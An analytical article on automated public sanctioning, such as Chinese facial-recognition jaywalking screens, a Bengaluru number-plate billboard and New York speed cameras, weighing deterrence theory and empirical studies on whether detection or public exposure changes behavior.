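# Does Automated Public Sanctioning Change Behavior? Evidence from Deterrence and Shaming, and What It Implies for AI-Enforced Social Control

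## What is automated public sanctioning, and what is claimed for it?

Automated public sanctioning is the use of machines to detect rule violations, identify the people responsible and expose them to an audience, with or without a further penalty. The best-known examples are the street screens that traffic police in several Chinese cities began installing in 2017, which showed the faces of pedestrians who had crossed on a red light. Officials and equipment suppliers say this exposure makes people obey. Research on deterrence, traffic cameras and shaming bears on whether they are right. The answer matters beyond road safety because whoever controls the equipment could use it to police many other kinds of conduct.

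### A red light in Jinan

*Facial recognition installed at Chinese crossroads to tackle jaywalking* (2017), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes a system in Jinan, the capital of Shandong province in eastern China. When a pedestrian crossed on red at an equipped junction, the system took several snapshots and a 15-second video. A screen at the crossing showed the snapshots immediately, so that the pedestrian could see they had been caught. Software then compared the face with pictures in the provincial police database, and an officer checked the match. Within 20 minutes the screen showed the photograph again with personal details such as an identity card number and a home address. The police hid several characters of both and displayed only adults. They then contacted the pedestrian and offered a choice of a 20-yuan fine (about $3), half an hour of instruction in traffic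 rules, or 20 minutes helping officers direct traffic. They might also post the details on Weibo, a microblogging site.

Other reports from those months differ on the details, probably because the police had not yet settled them. In early May, Zhang (2017), in *Jaywalkers in Jinan get high-tech slap in face*, described fines of up to 50 yuan, with letters to employers and publication in the media only for people who refused their punishment. By June, offenders appeared on the screen before they were fined. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that the published details included name, age and place of household registration, and that they would appear in newspapers, among other places.

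Shenzhen, in the south, had opened its own system on April 15, 2017, on a traffic island at one junction. It stored the faces of people who crossed on red and compared them to find repeat offenders, according to Ma on China Daily's language-learning site. The system's screen showed a photograph of the offense, the offender's family name and part of their identity number, and within a year the authorities had put the same information on a website, according to The Independent's *Chinese police to use facial recognition technology to send jaywalkers instant fines*. Other cities copied the idea. A photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows a similar screen in use in Nanjing in July 2019.

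### Five stages

Any such system has five stages: detecting a violation, identifying the violator, deciding that this person is responsible, exposing them, and adding a further penalty. Machines and people can divide the work differently at each stage.

In Jinan, the camera detected jaywalkers on its own, though people had chosen which crossings to watch. Software did most of the work of identifying them, and an officer confirmed the match. The officer's check is useful because software can misidentify people. In Ningbo, a jaywalking screen displayed the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric Appliances. South China Morning Post's *Facial recognition snares China's air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* reports that the camera had picked up her portrait from an advertisement on the side of a moving bus. The traffic police soon admitted the mistake.

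In Jinan, the same officer decided the case in the same act. Xinhua did not mention any chance for the pedestrian to object before the personal details were displayed. The first snapshots went up before anyone had looked at the case. The screen displayed people according to a policy, written by people, about whom to show and what to hide. The last stage took the most labor, since officers had to contact each offender and then run a class or supervise a shift of traffic duty. Intellifusion, which supplied Shenzhen's screens, wanted to automate that stage too, and was negotiating with phone carriers and social media platforms to text people as soon as they broke the rule.

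Three other systems fit the same scheme, and each leaves out or rearranges something.

| Stage | Jinan screens (2017) | Bengaluru billboard (2025) | Chinese court blacklist | New York speed cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Camera | Earlier traffic enforcement | Court, with help from asset searches | Speed sensor and camera |
| Identifying | Software, then an officer | Software, by number plate | Court, from the case file | Contractor and city, by number plate |
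| Deciding | Officer | No new decision | Court | Contractor, then a city technician |
| Exposing | Street screen, social media | Street screen | Searchable website | None |
| Further penalty | Fine, class or traffic duty | None beyond the existing fine | Travel and spending bans | Fine by mail |

The Bengaluru billboard went up in September 2025 at Trinity Circle, a busy junction in the south Indian city. Its camera could read a number plate from up to 100 meters away. Asianet Newsable reported that about ten seconds later the screen showed any unpaid fines, lapsed insurance or expired pollution certificate recorded against the vehicle in VAHAN, the national vehicle database. Shraddha AK reported in *Big boss watching! Digital billboard at Bengaluru's Trinity Circle displays traffic violations* that each plate stayed up for 30 to 40 seconds, and that a vehicle with a clean record got a thumbs-up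 and the message "Good job, keep it up". A representative of Cars24, the car-sales company behind the project, told her that the idea came from teachers who wrote the names of noisy pupils on the blackboard.

The billboard displayed traffic violations already on file rather than detecting new ones, and it identified the vehicle but did not name the driver. A private company, Cars24, was largely responsible for the display. The city's traffic police had discussed the idea with Cars24 and appeared as partners, but *Bengaluru* (Muttevi, 2025) reports their clarification that the effort was solely the company's and was limited to that one junction.

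China's court blacklist, formally the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors, is automated mainly after a court has decided whom to list. The Supreme People's Court started it in 2013 for people and companies that defy court rulings, most often by not paying what they owe. China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) sets out the six kinds of conduct that qualify, among them refusing to pay when able to, hiding property and breaking an order that restricts spending. Anyone can search the list, which gives a debtor's name, sex, age, identity number (now partly hidden) and outstanding debt. Most listings run for two years. A debtor who can pay but refuses stays on the list until one of several conditions is met, the most obvious being payment, so the debtor can usually end the exposure. The pedestrians exposed in Jinan had no comparable way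 to end theirs, because they could not undo the crossing.

Enforcement is automated once the court has decided. China Justice Observer's *How Does China's System of Dishonest Judgment Debtors Operate?* (2019) explains that the courts pass each listing to government departments, banks and companies, which then restrict what the debtor can do. Airlines and railways check identity cards and passports and refuse to sell tickets to listed people, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019).

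An ordinary speed camera has no audience, so it is not automated public sanctioning, but that difference makes it the most useful comparison. In New York City, a sensor triggers a camera when a vehicle passes through a school zone at more than ten miles per hour over the limit. The contractor, Verra, screens the images first and threw out 36.6 percent of the recorded events in 2022, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera* (2024). City technicians review the rest, and the city mails a notice to the vehicle's owner, regardless of who was driving.

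New York State's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1180-B* caps the fine at $50, plus $25 for ignoring the notice, and lets the owner contest it. The city must try to keep the driver's face out of the images and may not make them public. The penalty does not go on the owner's driving record or affect insurance. The cameras therefore detect violations and trigger fines on a very large scale, but hardly anyone except the owner learns of them.

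### What the promoters claim

Compliance means that people do what a rule requires, whatever their reason. It is measured by how people behave, not by how many are penalized. For example, Shenzhen police said that one screen in the city's Futian district had displayed 13,939 jaywalkers in ten months. That number could rise because more people crossed on red or because the cameras got better at catching them.

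It also matters which rule each system is meant to enforce. In Jinan it was stopping at a red light, and for the court blacklist it is obeying a judgment, usually an order to pay. The Bengaluru billboard involves two rules, the traffic rule the driver broke earlier and the duty to pay the resulting fine, and a driver may well pay the fine and keep speeding.

Deterrence is compliance out of concern about punishment. General deterrence occurs when people at large refrain from a violation because they know that violators get punished. Specific deterrence occurs when being punished keeps a person from repeating the violation. For example, a commuter who sees a stranger's face on the screen and waits for the green light shows general deterrence, while the stranger who waits the next morning shows specific deterrence.

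Penalties also differ in who imposes them. Formal penalties, such as a fine, a compulsory class, or a ban on buying plane tickets, come from an authority acting under a rule. Informal penalties come from other people and include disapproval, mockery, a colder manner at work, and the embarrassment of expecting any of these. Public exposure combines the two. An authority decides to display the offender's face, but most of the harm, if there is any, has to come from the people who see it, so the display has little effect if no one recognizes the offender or cares.

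In *Jaywalkers under surveillance in Shenzhen soon to be punished via text messages*, Li quotes Wang Jun, Intellifusion's director of marketing solutions, as saying that jaywalking "can hardly be resolved just by imposing fines or taking photos", but that "a combination of technology and psychology" would "greatly reduce instances of jaywalking and will prevent repeat offences". The claim about reducing jaywalking mostly concerns general deterrence, and the claim about repeat offences concerns specific deterrence. The South China Morning Post described the purpose of the Shenzhen screens as "to shame them into complying". Cao (2026) writes in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* that China's top court uses exposure on the blacklist "as a mechanism to compel compliance".

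The Logical Indian's *Bengaluru Launches India's First AI-Powered Billboard to Display Pending Challans* reports that Karthik Reddy, the city's joint commissioner for traffic, wanted to show violations publicly to the people who commit them "so they reflect and become responsible citizens". In Media4Growth's *When AI met the streets*, Cars24 co-founder Gajendra Jangid said the intention was to remind people rather than shame them, but he also compared the effect to hearing your name called in school assembly, where others hear it too.

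Underneath the differences the claim is the same: exposure makes people obey.

### Two effects inside one claim

That claim covers two effects. The detection effect is the change in behavior due to a higher chance of being caught. The publicity effect is the change due to being exposed to other people, beyond the effect of any fine or restriction. Jinan's police introduced automated detection and public exposure at the same time. Before the cameras, people who crossed on red had little reason to expect any consequence. Afterwards, they were likely to be identified, and faced a fine and public display.

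A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. Let p₀ be the chance of getting caught before the cameras and p₁ the chance afterwards, F the fine, and S what the exposure costs the offender in embarrassment or standing, expressed in money. The expected cost of crossing on red rises from p₀F to p₁(F + S). The increase is

(p₁ − p₀)F + p₁S

The first term comes from detection and the second from publicity. Suppose police used to stop one offender in 500, cameras now catch half, the fine is 20 yuan, and exposure feels as bad as losing 30 yuan. Better detection then adds 9.96 yuan to the expected cost of each crossing, and publicity adds 15. If nobody minds the screen, S is zero and the 9.96 yuan remains, which may be enough to keep most people on the curb. Real pedestrians do not calculate like this, and they act on their perceived chance of being caught, not the true one. Because S is multiplied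 by p₁, a screen can only shame people the cameras catch, and anything that improves detection also increases publicity.

So a fall in recorded violations does not by itself show which effect produced it. Jinan's police reported a drop from 200 cases a day to 20 at one major intersection. Cameras with privately mailed fines might have achieved the same drop, or the screens might have caused most of it.

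Recorded violations can also fall while behavior barely changes. Pedestrians can cross on red at a junction without a camera, or keep their faces down. New York's auditors found more than a million speeding events in the first half of 2023 that produced no notice because the number plate was missing, temporary or obstructed. Other measures may also coincide with the new equipment. Jinan's cameras were part of a planned 100-day campaign, and Bengaluru's billboard followed within weeks of a half-price offer on outstanding fines, under which the police had collected money on some 3.8 million cases. A change in payments around Trinity Circle that autumn could be partly due to the end of the offer, or to drivers learning of fines they had not known about. Reddy thought that many drivers had broken rules unknowingly, and a private letter might have worked as well for them.

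To separate the effects of detection, fines and public exposure, a city would have to vary them across crossings. Some crossings would have cameras and private fines, some cameras and a screen but no fine, some all three, and some none. Observers would count everyone who crossed on red, whether or not they were caught. Existing systems happen to resemble parts of this design. Speed cameras raise detection without exposing anyone. The Bengaluru billboard added public exposure to violations that police had already recorded and fined, but it also added a reminder. Wang expected texted fines to make Shenzhen's screens unnecessary. A text message has no audience, so publicity could not explain any compliance it produced.

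Even a clean comparison between crossings with and without a screen would not separate the effect of shaming from the effect of detection. A screen full of faces also shows passers-by that the cameras work and that the police follow up, and they may stop at the next red light for that reason, even if they don't fear embarrassment. This is a detection effect, because the display has raised their estimate of p₁. A plain sign could give the same information without showing anyone's face. New York's law requires such a sign, with the words "photo enforced" below the speed limit.

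## Why should a higher chance of being caught change behavior?

Both effects rest on the idea that people weigh what they gain by breaking a rule against what they are likely to lose. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria gave the classic statement of this idea in *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764). He wrote that for a punishment to work "the evil it occasions should exceed the good expected from the crime", allowing for the chance of escape, and he called anything harsher tyrannical. He also thought that a small but certain punishment would impress people more than a severe one they hoped to avoid.

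Two centuries later the economist Gary Becker gave the idea a mathematical form. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. He meant this to cover any law, and jaywalking is among his examples. Suppose an offense is worth Y to someone, the chance of getting caught is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing an amount f. The value they can expect from the offense is

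p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where U(x) is how much the person values an amount x. The first part covers getting caught and the second getting away with it. If every yuan matters equally to this person, U(x) is just x and the whole expression shrinks to Y − pf. The offense then pays whenever the gain is larger than p times f.

Becker's f stands for any punishment, converted into money, so it can take in both the fine and the cost of exposure from the earlier arithmetic. With f now for the fine alone, s for exposure and b for the gain from the violation, a person breaks the rule when

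b > p(f + s)

As before, what counts is p as the person perceives it.

### What the model predicts

Suppose crossing on red is worth 30 yuan to a pedestrian. The fine is 50 yuan, and appearing on a street screen would feel like losing another 20.

| Perceived chance of getting caught | Expected cost, fine only | Expected cost, fine and screen | Does the pedestrian cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes, with or without the screen |
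| 0.5 | 25 | 35 | Only if there is no screen |
| 0.9 | 45 | 63 | No, with or without the screen |

The fine alone deters this pedestrian once p passes 30/50, or 0.6. Adding the screen lowers that threshold to 30/70, about 0.43, so the screen changes the pedestrian's decision only if the perceived risk lies between 0.43 and 0.6. At a risk of 0.01, exposure would have to feel worse than losing 2,950 yuan to deter the pedestrian, so a screen is almost useless where the police rarely catch anyone.

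Pedestrians gain different amounts from crossing. At a 0.9 chance of being caught, the fine stops everyone whose gain is below 45 yuan, and the screen also stops those whose gain is between 45 and 63. We would need evidence to know whether many pedestrians are in that range. The value of s may also fall, because a screen that shows hundreds of faces a week could make each appearance less embarrassing.

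Machines that raise p must also raise it past a threshold to change behavior. If cameras lift the perceived risk from 0.01 to 0.3, our pedestrian's expected cost rises to 21 yuan with the screen, and they still cross. *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (Nagin, Solow and Lum, 2015) builds its model around this threshold, the highest risk of arrest that an offender will accept. If the police raise the risk but leave it below the threshold, they make more arrests without preventing any crime.

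The reverse can happen too. In one of their examples, offenders accept a risk of being caught of up to 40 percent, and the police solve 30 percent of crimes. If the police protect all the targets that carried a risk between 30 and 40 percent, nobody attacks those targets. Crime falls by more than half, but the share of crimes solved also falls, to 22.5 percent, because the targets still attacked are those that carry the least risk for offenders. This is one more reason not to judge Shenzhen's screens by the number of jaywalkers they displayed.

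The same model includes two kinds of shame. One comes from other people after an arrest, so the offender faces it only with probability p. The offender feels the other kind, like a guilty conscience, even if p is zero. A street screen adds to the first kind. People who obey because they believe in the rule are responding to something closer to the second.

### Certainty of arrest

Criminologists call the likelihood of punishment its certainty and the harshness its severity. Becker's formula implies that, for a person who is indifferent to risk, a 10 percent increase in certainty deters as much as a 10 percent increase in severity. Judges had long held that certainty matters more, and Becker explained this by arguing that offenders like taking risks.

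Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a different explanation in *Deterrence* (2017). He points out that much of the penalty for crime is informal, and that an arrest can trigger it whatever sentence follows. In the example above, with p at 0.5, raising p by a tenth increases the expected cost from 35 to 38.50 yuan, while raising the fine by a tenth increases it only to 37.50. The gap widens as people have more to fear from exposure.

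Nagin's review is the best-known source for the claim that the certainty of punishment deters crime and its severity mostly does not. On severity, he relies on five studies of imprisonment. One examined California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people who had two strikes with 25 years or more in prison for a third. It compared them with people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser offense. Arrests were about 20 percent lower in the two-strike group, a reduction that probably did not justify the cost of the prison terms. Another study found no meaningful drop in offending when young people in Florida turned 18 and became subject to harsher adult courts. Extra federal prison time for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.

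The evidence on the certainty of being caught comes mostly from policing. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on patrols, changed less. When terrorism alerts brought more officers to the National Mall area of Washington, D.C., crime there fell. In a randomized experiment, Sherman and Weisburd doubled patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls about crime were 6 to 13 percent lower there than at similar places where patrols stayed the same. These studies are persuasive because neither the alerts nor the random assignment depended on how much crime there was beforehand.

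Nagin then narrows the claim to the chance of being caught, because almost all the evidence concerns that step. Punishment also requires prosecutors to bring charges and a court to convict and pass sentence. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the National Institute of Justice's summary of his work, reports no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment deters more. Still, arrest must lead to something unpleasant. One of the five prison studies was a randomized trial of ways to collect overdue court fines, and the method that worked was the imminent threat of jail, even for a short time. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that the name refers to jail rather than to certainty.

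Nagin distinguishes two ways the police raise the risk of arrest. As "apprehension agents", they catch people after a crime. As "sentinels", they stand where a crime might happen, and a would-be robber sees them and gives up. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels. Studies have found that police don't catch more offenders when they respond faster to emergency calls, probably because most people call after the offender has left.

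That distinction makes the finding harder to apply to machines. *Increasing the Certainty of Punishment* (2026), from the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures, cites the deterrence research in support of cameras and says facial recognition is worth trying. But an officer can physically stop a robbery, so the robber may get nothing for the risk. A camera above a crossing can't stop a pedestrian from reaching the other side. It can only lead to a penalty later, which is closer to the apprehension role, where Nagin finds little evidence of deterrence. On the other hand, detectives solve only a minority of many kinds of crime, while a camera that records continuously could catch most violations at its crossing. The policing studies make a detection effect plausible for cameras, but they don't show how large it would be.

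### How people learn the odds

All of this depends on what people believe p to be, which may have little to do with its true value. *Arrested Development*, an article on perceptions of risk, cites several studies that found no link between the actual risk of punishment and people's estimates of it. A city could install hundreds of cameras without changing behavior if pedestrians did not notice them.

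People do learn from their own experience, however. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga used a survey that followed high-risk young people in Denver. The young people's estimates of risk fitted a Bayesian model, in which a person starts with a belief and shifts it a little with each new piece of evidence, including what happens to friends.

As a simplified example, suppose a pedestrian estimates the chance of being caught as if they had crossed on red ten times and been caught once, which gives 1/10. If the police catch them on the next crossing, the estimate rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent. If not, it falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent. Someone who has crossed a hundred times and been caught ten times also starts at 10 percent, but another penalty raises their estimate only to 11/101, or just under 11 percent. One penalty therefore changes the estimate much more for people with little experience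 of crossing on red.

Young offenders seem to revise their estimates of the chance of getting caught based on what happens to them. In *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders*, Anwar and Loughran (2011) estimated that a young person arrested after a single crime rated that chance 6.3 percent higher than if they had escaped arrest. More experienced offenders raised their estimates less. The data came from a project that followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. In *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, a review of the project's findings, Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) report that offenders who got away with a crime lowered their estimates.

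They also found a threshold, which the simple model does not require. Among offenders who put their risk of being caught below about 30 percent, a higher estimate made no difference to how much crime they reported committing. Between 30 and 90 percent, reported crime fell steadily as the estimate rose, and above 90 percent it fell much faster. These were mostly teenagers convicted of felonies, describing their own conduct, so the exact figures may not carry over to pedestrians. But if minor offenses have a similar threshold, cameras might raise the perceived risk above it, which ordinary policing would rarely do because no police force spends that much effort on people crossing the road.

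The belief that one is likely to be caught can also fade. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024) describes a publicized crackdown that reduced drunk driving until drivers realized that the true risk was still low. Drunk driving then returned to its earlier level. The effects of police crackdowns often fade in this way.

Evidence from speed cameras in Říčany, a town just outside Prague, is more encouraging. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler 2020) uses speed records for every car that passed the cameras, speeding or not. The town ticketed only cars going at least 14 kilometers per hour over the limit and did not disclose this threshold. Cars just above and just below it were nearly alike, so later differences between them could be attributed to the ticket. Ticketed cars exceeded the limit on 20 percent of later trips instead of 30 percent, and their chance of getting another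 ticket fell by 70 percent. The reduction in speeding persisted two years later.

This effect lasted, unlike that of the drunk-driving crackdown, partly because the cameras stayed. Drivers who slow down also have fewer chances to learn that they could have sped without being caught, so their estimate of the risk is less likely to fall. Nor did drivers work out the secret threshold above the limit at which tickets were issued. Most of those who changed their driving slowed to just under the limit, rather than to just below the threshold.

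The Říčany results also indicate that informal costs, Nagin's explanation for why certainty matters more than severity, cannot be the whole reason. The tickets came by mail, with no audience, so they carried little or no informal cost. Yet receiving a ticket had a large effect, while more than doubling the fine, from about $40 to $85, had no statistically significant extra effect on average. Dušek and Traxler think drivers learn one rough lesson from a ticket, that the limit is enforced, and largely ignore the size of the fine.

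### Certainty, severity and speed together

Beccaria's theory had a third ingredient, celerity, or how soon punishment follows the offense. In *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025), the criminologists Daniel Mears and Mark Stafford object that researchers usually study one ingredient alone, most often certainty, although every punishment has some degree of all three. They think the effect of each may depend on the others. Severity might deter little when certainty is low but a good deal when it is high.

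In the formula b > p(f + s), a larger fine matters more when p, the chance of being caught, is higher. Doubling the fine from 50 to 100 yuan adds half a yuan to the expected cost when p is 0.01, and 45 yuan when p is 0.9. Most research on severity concerns crimes that police often fail to solve, where the model predicts a weak effect. We can't infer from that research what a larger fine would do at a crossing where cameras catch nearly everyone. In Říčany, cameras caught speeders reliably and the larger fine still added little deterrence, which partially answers the question.

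Theory doesn't clearly predict whether swifter punishment deters more. Most people would rather pay a fine later, which makes a quick one slightly worse. But someone dreading an embarrassment might prefer to get it over with, so a delay would make it worse. Evidence is also scarce. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) surveyed economists and criminologists who study crime. They found that 48 percent thought swiftness played a major role in deterrence, while 35 percent knew of no evidence on the question.

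In an experiment in Říčany, researchers changed the software so that it processed speeding tickets in random order. Some went out within four days of the offense and others typically after two to four weeks. Drivers slowed down by the same amount either way. Delays of up to three months, caused by a backlog when the cameras were new, made no difference to speeding either, but tickets sent after four weeks or more were 7 to 9 percent less likely to be paid on time. The researchers suggest that a late ticket makes the authority look slow, so people worry less about not paying. Even the fast tickets took a day or more, whereas Jinan's screen showed offenders within minutes, so the Říčany results don't show what a response that quick would do.

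Hawaii's HOPE program, the best-known program built on swiftness, promised people on probation a certain and immediate penalty for violations such as a failed drug test. Early results were good, but later trials of similar programs did not reproduce them. HOPE also has the problem that Mears and Stafford describe. Like Jinan's police, it changed the certainty, severity and swiftness of punishment all at once, so its results could not show which change had worked.

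Mears and Stafford go further and say it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters at all. That seems too pessimistic about policing, where randomized experiments have found less crime in places with more patrols. Their criticism is stronger against general statements such as "certainty works and severity doesn't", which leave out how severe the certain punishment was. They also want researchers to count the rewards of obeying. In the formula, b would then be the gain from crossing on red minus the gain from waiting, which for most pedestrians is a slightly safer crossing.

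### Where the calculation breaks down

Some people don't weigh the risk of being caught before they act. Tyler's review finds that deterrence works for crimes with an economic motive, such as burglary, and fails for acts committed in the heat of the moment, which often involve alcohol or drugs. A drunk man may know there is a camera and not think of it when he steps into the road. Even for people who think ahead, the effects are usually modest. In one study Tyler cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use.

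The model also assumes that people have something to lose. According to Loughran and colleagues, arresting people for domestic violence in Milwaukee made those who were married and employed less likely to be violent again, and those who were unmarried and unemployed more likely. For someone with no money and no reputation to protect, f and s are both close to zero, so raising p to 1 barely changes the expected cost. That explains why arrest might fail to deter, but not why it made further violence more likely, which suggests that punishment can provoke people in ways the formula omits.

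People cannot be deterred from breaking a rule they have never heard of. The National Institute of Justice gives ignorance of penalties as one reason why raising them does so little, and Beccaria wanted laws to be "clear and simple" to prevent crime. Uncertainty about the odds of being caught, however, can strengthen deterrence. Loughran and colleagues found that among offenders who thought the risk was low, those who were less sure of their estimate were more easily deterred from crimes committed for money. The same thing seems to have happened in Říčany, where drivers did not know how much speeding the town would tolerate and so slowed down more than they had to. An authority may therefore do best to publicize the rule and say little about how it is enforced, though that makes it harder for the public to check whom the authority punishes.

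Finally, people can move the violation somewhere else or switch to one that nobody is watching for, which is called displacement. Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of crimes committed for money, though possibly by less. If the perceived risk rises less for other crimes, people may still switch to them. Yet studies of concentrated policing have mostly found no displacement to the surrounding streets, and sometimes crime fell there as well. In Říčany, ticketed drivers also slowed down at other cameras and showed no sign of speeding up on unmonitored roads to compensate.

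Jaywalking may be easier to displace than burglary or driving offenses. A burglar has to find another suitable house and a driver has to take another road, but a pedestrian avoiding a camera can often cross fifty meters farther along.

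## What happens when machines catch violations but expose nobody?

Speed cameras are the closest test of this question because they make a fine much more likely without exposing anyone. Any change they cause in how people drive therefore comes from detection.

### New York's speed cameras

New York City started with speed cameras in 20 school zones in 2014 and had more than 2,200 cameras by the end of 2023. Because they went up at different times in different places, *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) could estimate their effect with difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in collisions near new cameras and subtracts the change over the same months in places that did not get one. If collisions fell by 10 percent near the cameras and by 4 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a reduction of about 6 percentage points.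 The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected the whole city, such as the pandemic, but the estimate is right only if both sets of places would have changed alike without the cameras.

An analysis of records of 700,000 collisions and 200,000 injuries found that a new camera reduced collisions by an average of 5 percent a month and injuries by 2.5 percent. Over the first seven months, that added up to 30 percent fewer collisions and 16 percent fewer injuries. Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that the effect occurred within 900 feet of the camera and that speeding violations dropped sharply from the second month. That delay makes sense if many drivers learn about a camera from a notice in the mail.

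The cameras achieved this with a mild penalty, a $50 fine at any speed. A first speeding ticket from a police officer costs between $90 and $600 plus an $88 surcharge, and adds 4 to 11 points to the driver's license, according to the New York City Department of Transportation's *New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program 2024 Report* (2024). Near the cameras, drivers became much more likely to be punished, though much more lightly, and the streets became safer. This strongly supports the principle that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

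Other estimates for New York are mostly smaller. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports 14 percent fewer crashes in a study of more than 1,800 cameras from 2019 to 2021. For cameras installed in 2022, NYC DOT compared the half-mile of road around each camera with stretches farther along the same road. Between 2021 and 2023, injuries and deaths fell by 3 percent near the cameras and rose by 11 percent on the other stretches, a gap of 14 points. If drivers slowed for the camera and sped up afterwards, some of that gap would come from crashes shifting down the road.

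A change in the cameras' hours provides a better test. Until August 2022, state law allowed them to operate only on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Then all the cameras began running around the clock at the same time, so the result cannot depend on which streets the city chose. NYC DOT compared injuries in the year before the change with injuries in the year after.

| Change in injuries | Nights and weekends (cameras newly on) | Weekday daytime (cameras already on) |
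|---|---|---|
| Near cameras | −7.6% | +3.7% |
| Comparison locations | +1.4% | +5.6% |

Camera locations did 9 points better than the comparison locations in the newly covered hours, but only about 2 points better in the hours when the cameras had already been running. Switching the cameras on therefore seems to have reduced injuries by roughly 7 percent.

The city's most widely quoted figure is less reliable. NYC DOT (2025) announced a "94 percent reduction in speeding" at camera locations while asking the state legislature to renew the program. The figure measures the fall in tickets per camera per day since 2014. Some of that fall comes from drivers who hide their plates. Early in the program, about 10 percent of camera triggers produced no ticket, and by 2023, 45 percent produced none. Correcting for this reduces the fall only to about 90 percent. A bigger problem is that the average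 covers different cameras in different years. If the city put its first cameras on its worst streets, tickets per camera would fall as it added calmer ones, even if nobody slowed down. The New York University researchers, who followed the same sites over time, found a fall of 75 percent.

Tickets also don't record drivers who go up to ten miles per hour over the limit. New York's threshold is public, unlike Říčany's, so a driver there can speed without getting a ticket.

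### Drivers who keep speeding

The cameras ticketed about 2.5 million vehicles in 2023, and 74 percent of those vehicles received only one or two tickets. NYC DOT takes this as a sign that most drivers learn quickly. Some probably do, but half of all tickets went to vehicles registered outside the city, and many of their drivers may pass a camera only a few times a year. The Říčany study is better evidence that getting a ticket changes how people drive.

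At the other end, about 69,000 vehicles, fewer than 3 percent of those ticketed, received ten or more tickets each. The city's counts imply that together they received about 1.1 million tickets, nearly a fifth of the total. About 12,000 vehicles had more than 20 tickets, and these were five times as likely as the average vehicle to be in a crash that killed or severely injured someone. Vehicles with 30 tickets were more than 50 times as likely. The press release refers to "drivers", but the cameras identify only vehicles.

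Someone with 21 tickets in a year has little reason to doubt that the cameras work. In the formula b > p(f + s), p is high for this driver and s is zero, so the formula compares the gain from speeding with a $50 fine. Twenty-one tickets cost $1,050 a year, or about $20 a week, which some people will pay for a faster trip. Others may ignore the notices, drive a vehicle that someone else pays for, or not think about cameras when in a hurry. The city's data cannot separate these groups, which need different remedies. A higher fine might stop a driver who can afford $50 but not one who never pays.

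So the certainty of a fine does not deter everyone when the fine is small and never increases. We can't conclude that a larger fine would also fail, because New York charges the same $50 for the thirtieth ticket as for the first. Doubling the fine had no significant extra effect in Říčany, but that was an average over all ticketed drivers, few of whom would have resembled this group. NYC DOT thinks $50 is too little for them. It has proposed fitting their vehicles with a device that prevents them from exceeding the speed limit, an approach that does not rely on deterrence.

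Other drivers respond to the certainty of a ticket by covering, faking or removing their plates, which brings their probability of punishment (p) close to zero again. Such plates now prevent tickets in more than 3 million camera events a year, compared with 5.9 million tickets issued.

Supporters of public exposure could argue that private fines do too little to deter repeat speeders. That is a fair reason to try something else, but public screens can't be used to shame car owners whose plates the camera can't read.

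### Machine learning cameras in a Chinese city

New York's cameras measure only speed. Cheng, Dong and Pang (2025), in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, studied a city in southern China that was installing two kinds of camera between 2014 and 2016. The conventional kind relied on a sensor under the road and caught only red-light running and driving the wrong way. The newer kind recorded video continuously and used machine learning to recognize about thirty violations, including speeding and driving in the wrong lane. Both systems automatically texted offenders about the violation and the fine. This is close to what Intellifusion wanted for Shenzhen's jaywalkers, but without the street screen.

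The researchers used police reports on 51,364 accidents within 100 meters of an intersection to compare intersections that got cameras during those years with similar ones that got them later. Accidents fell by 8.3 percent near the machine learning cameras, and the drop lasted. Total accidents did not change significantly near the conventional cameras, though accidents caused by the two violations those cameras could detect did fall.

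An average intersection without cameras had about one accident every two months, so an 8.3 percent reduction amounts to one fewer accident every two years. Cheng and colleagues estimate that installing the new cameras at all 2,522 intersections with traffic lights would have prevented 1,190 accidents a year.

Fines and penalty points also fell near the machine learning cameras. This is more informative than a fall in New York's tickets because cameras that recognize thirty violations instead of two should produce more penalties if drivers don't change their behavior. The drop therefore suggests that drivers broke fewer rules.

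The researchers offer three explanations for the fall in accidents:

- **Automated detection.** Accidents linked to violations that the new cameras could recognize fell by 5.5 percent.
- **Continuous recording.** Some violations, such as texting at the wheel, were beyond the software but visible on video, which could help police decide who was at fault. Accidents of this kind fell by 4.6 percent.
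- **Driver learning.** Where an intersection had only a conventional camera but a machine learning camera went up 100 to 300 meters away, accidents at the first intersection fell by 8.5 percent. The two kinds look alike, so drivers may have assumed that the old camera could also catch them.

The evidence for automated detection is the most convincing, partly because accidents caused by drunk or unlicensed driving, which neither camera could detect, did not change. The recording result is harder to interpret because police sometimes lacked the evidence to file accidents under specific causes, and better video may have moved some of these out of the vague categories. The estimate for driver learning was only marginally significant in the main method, though a second method gave a larger and clearer effect.

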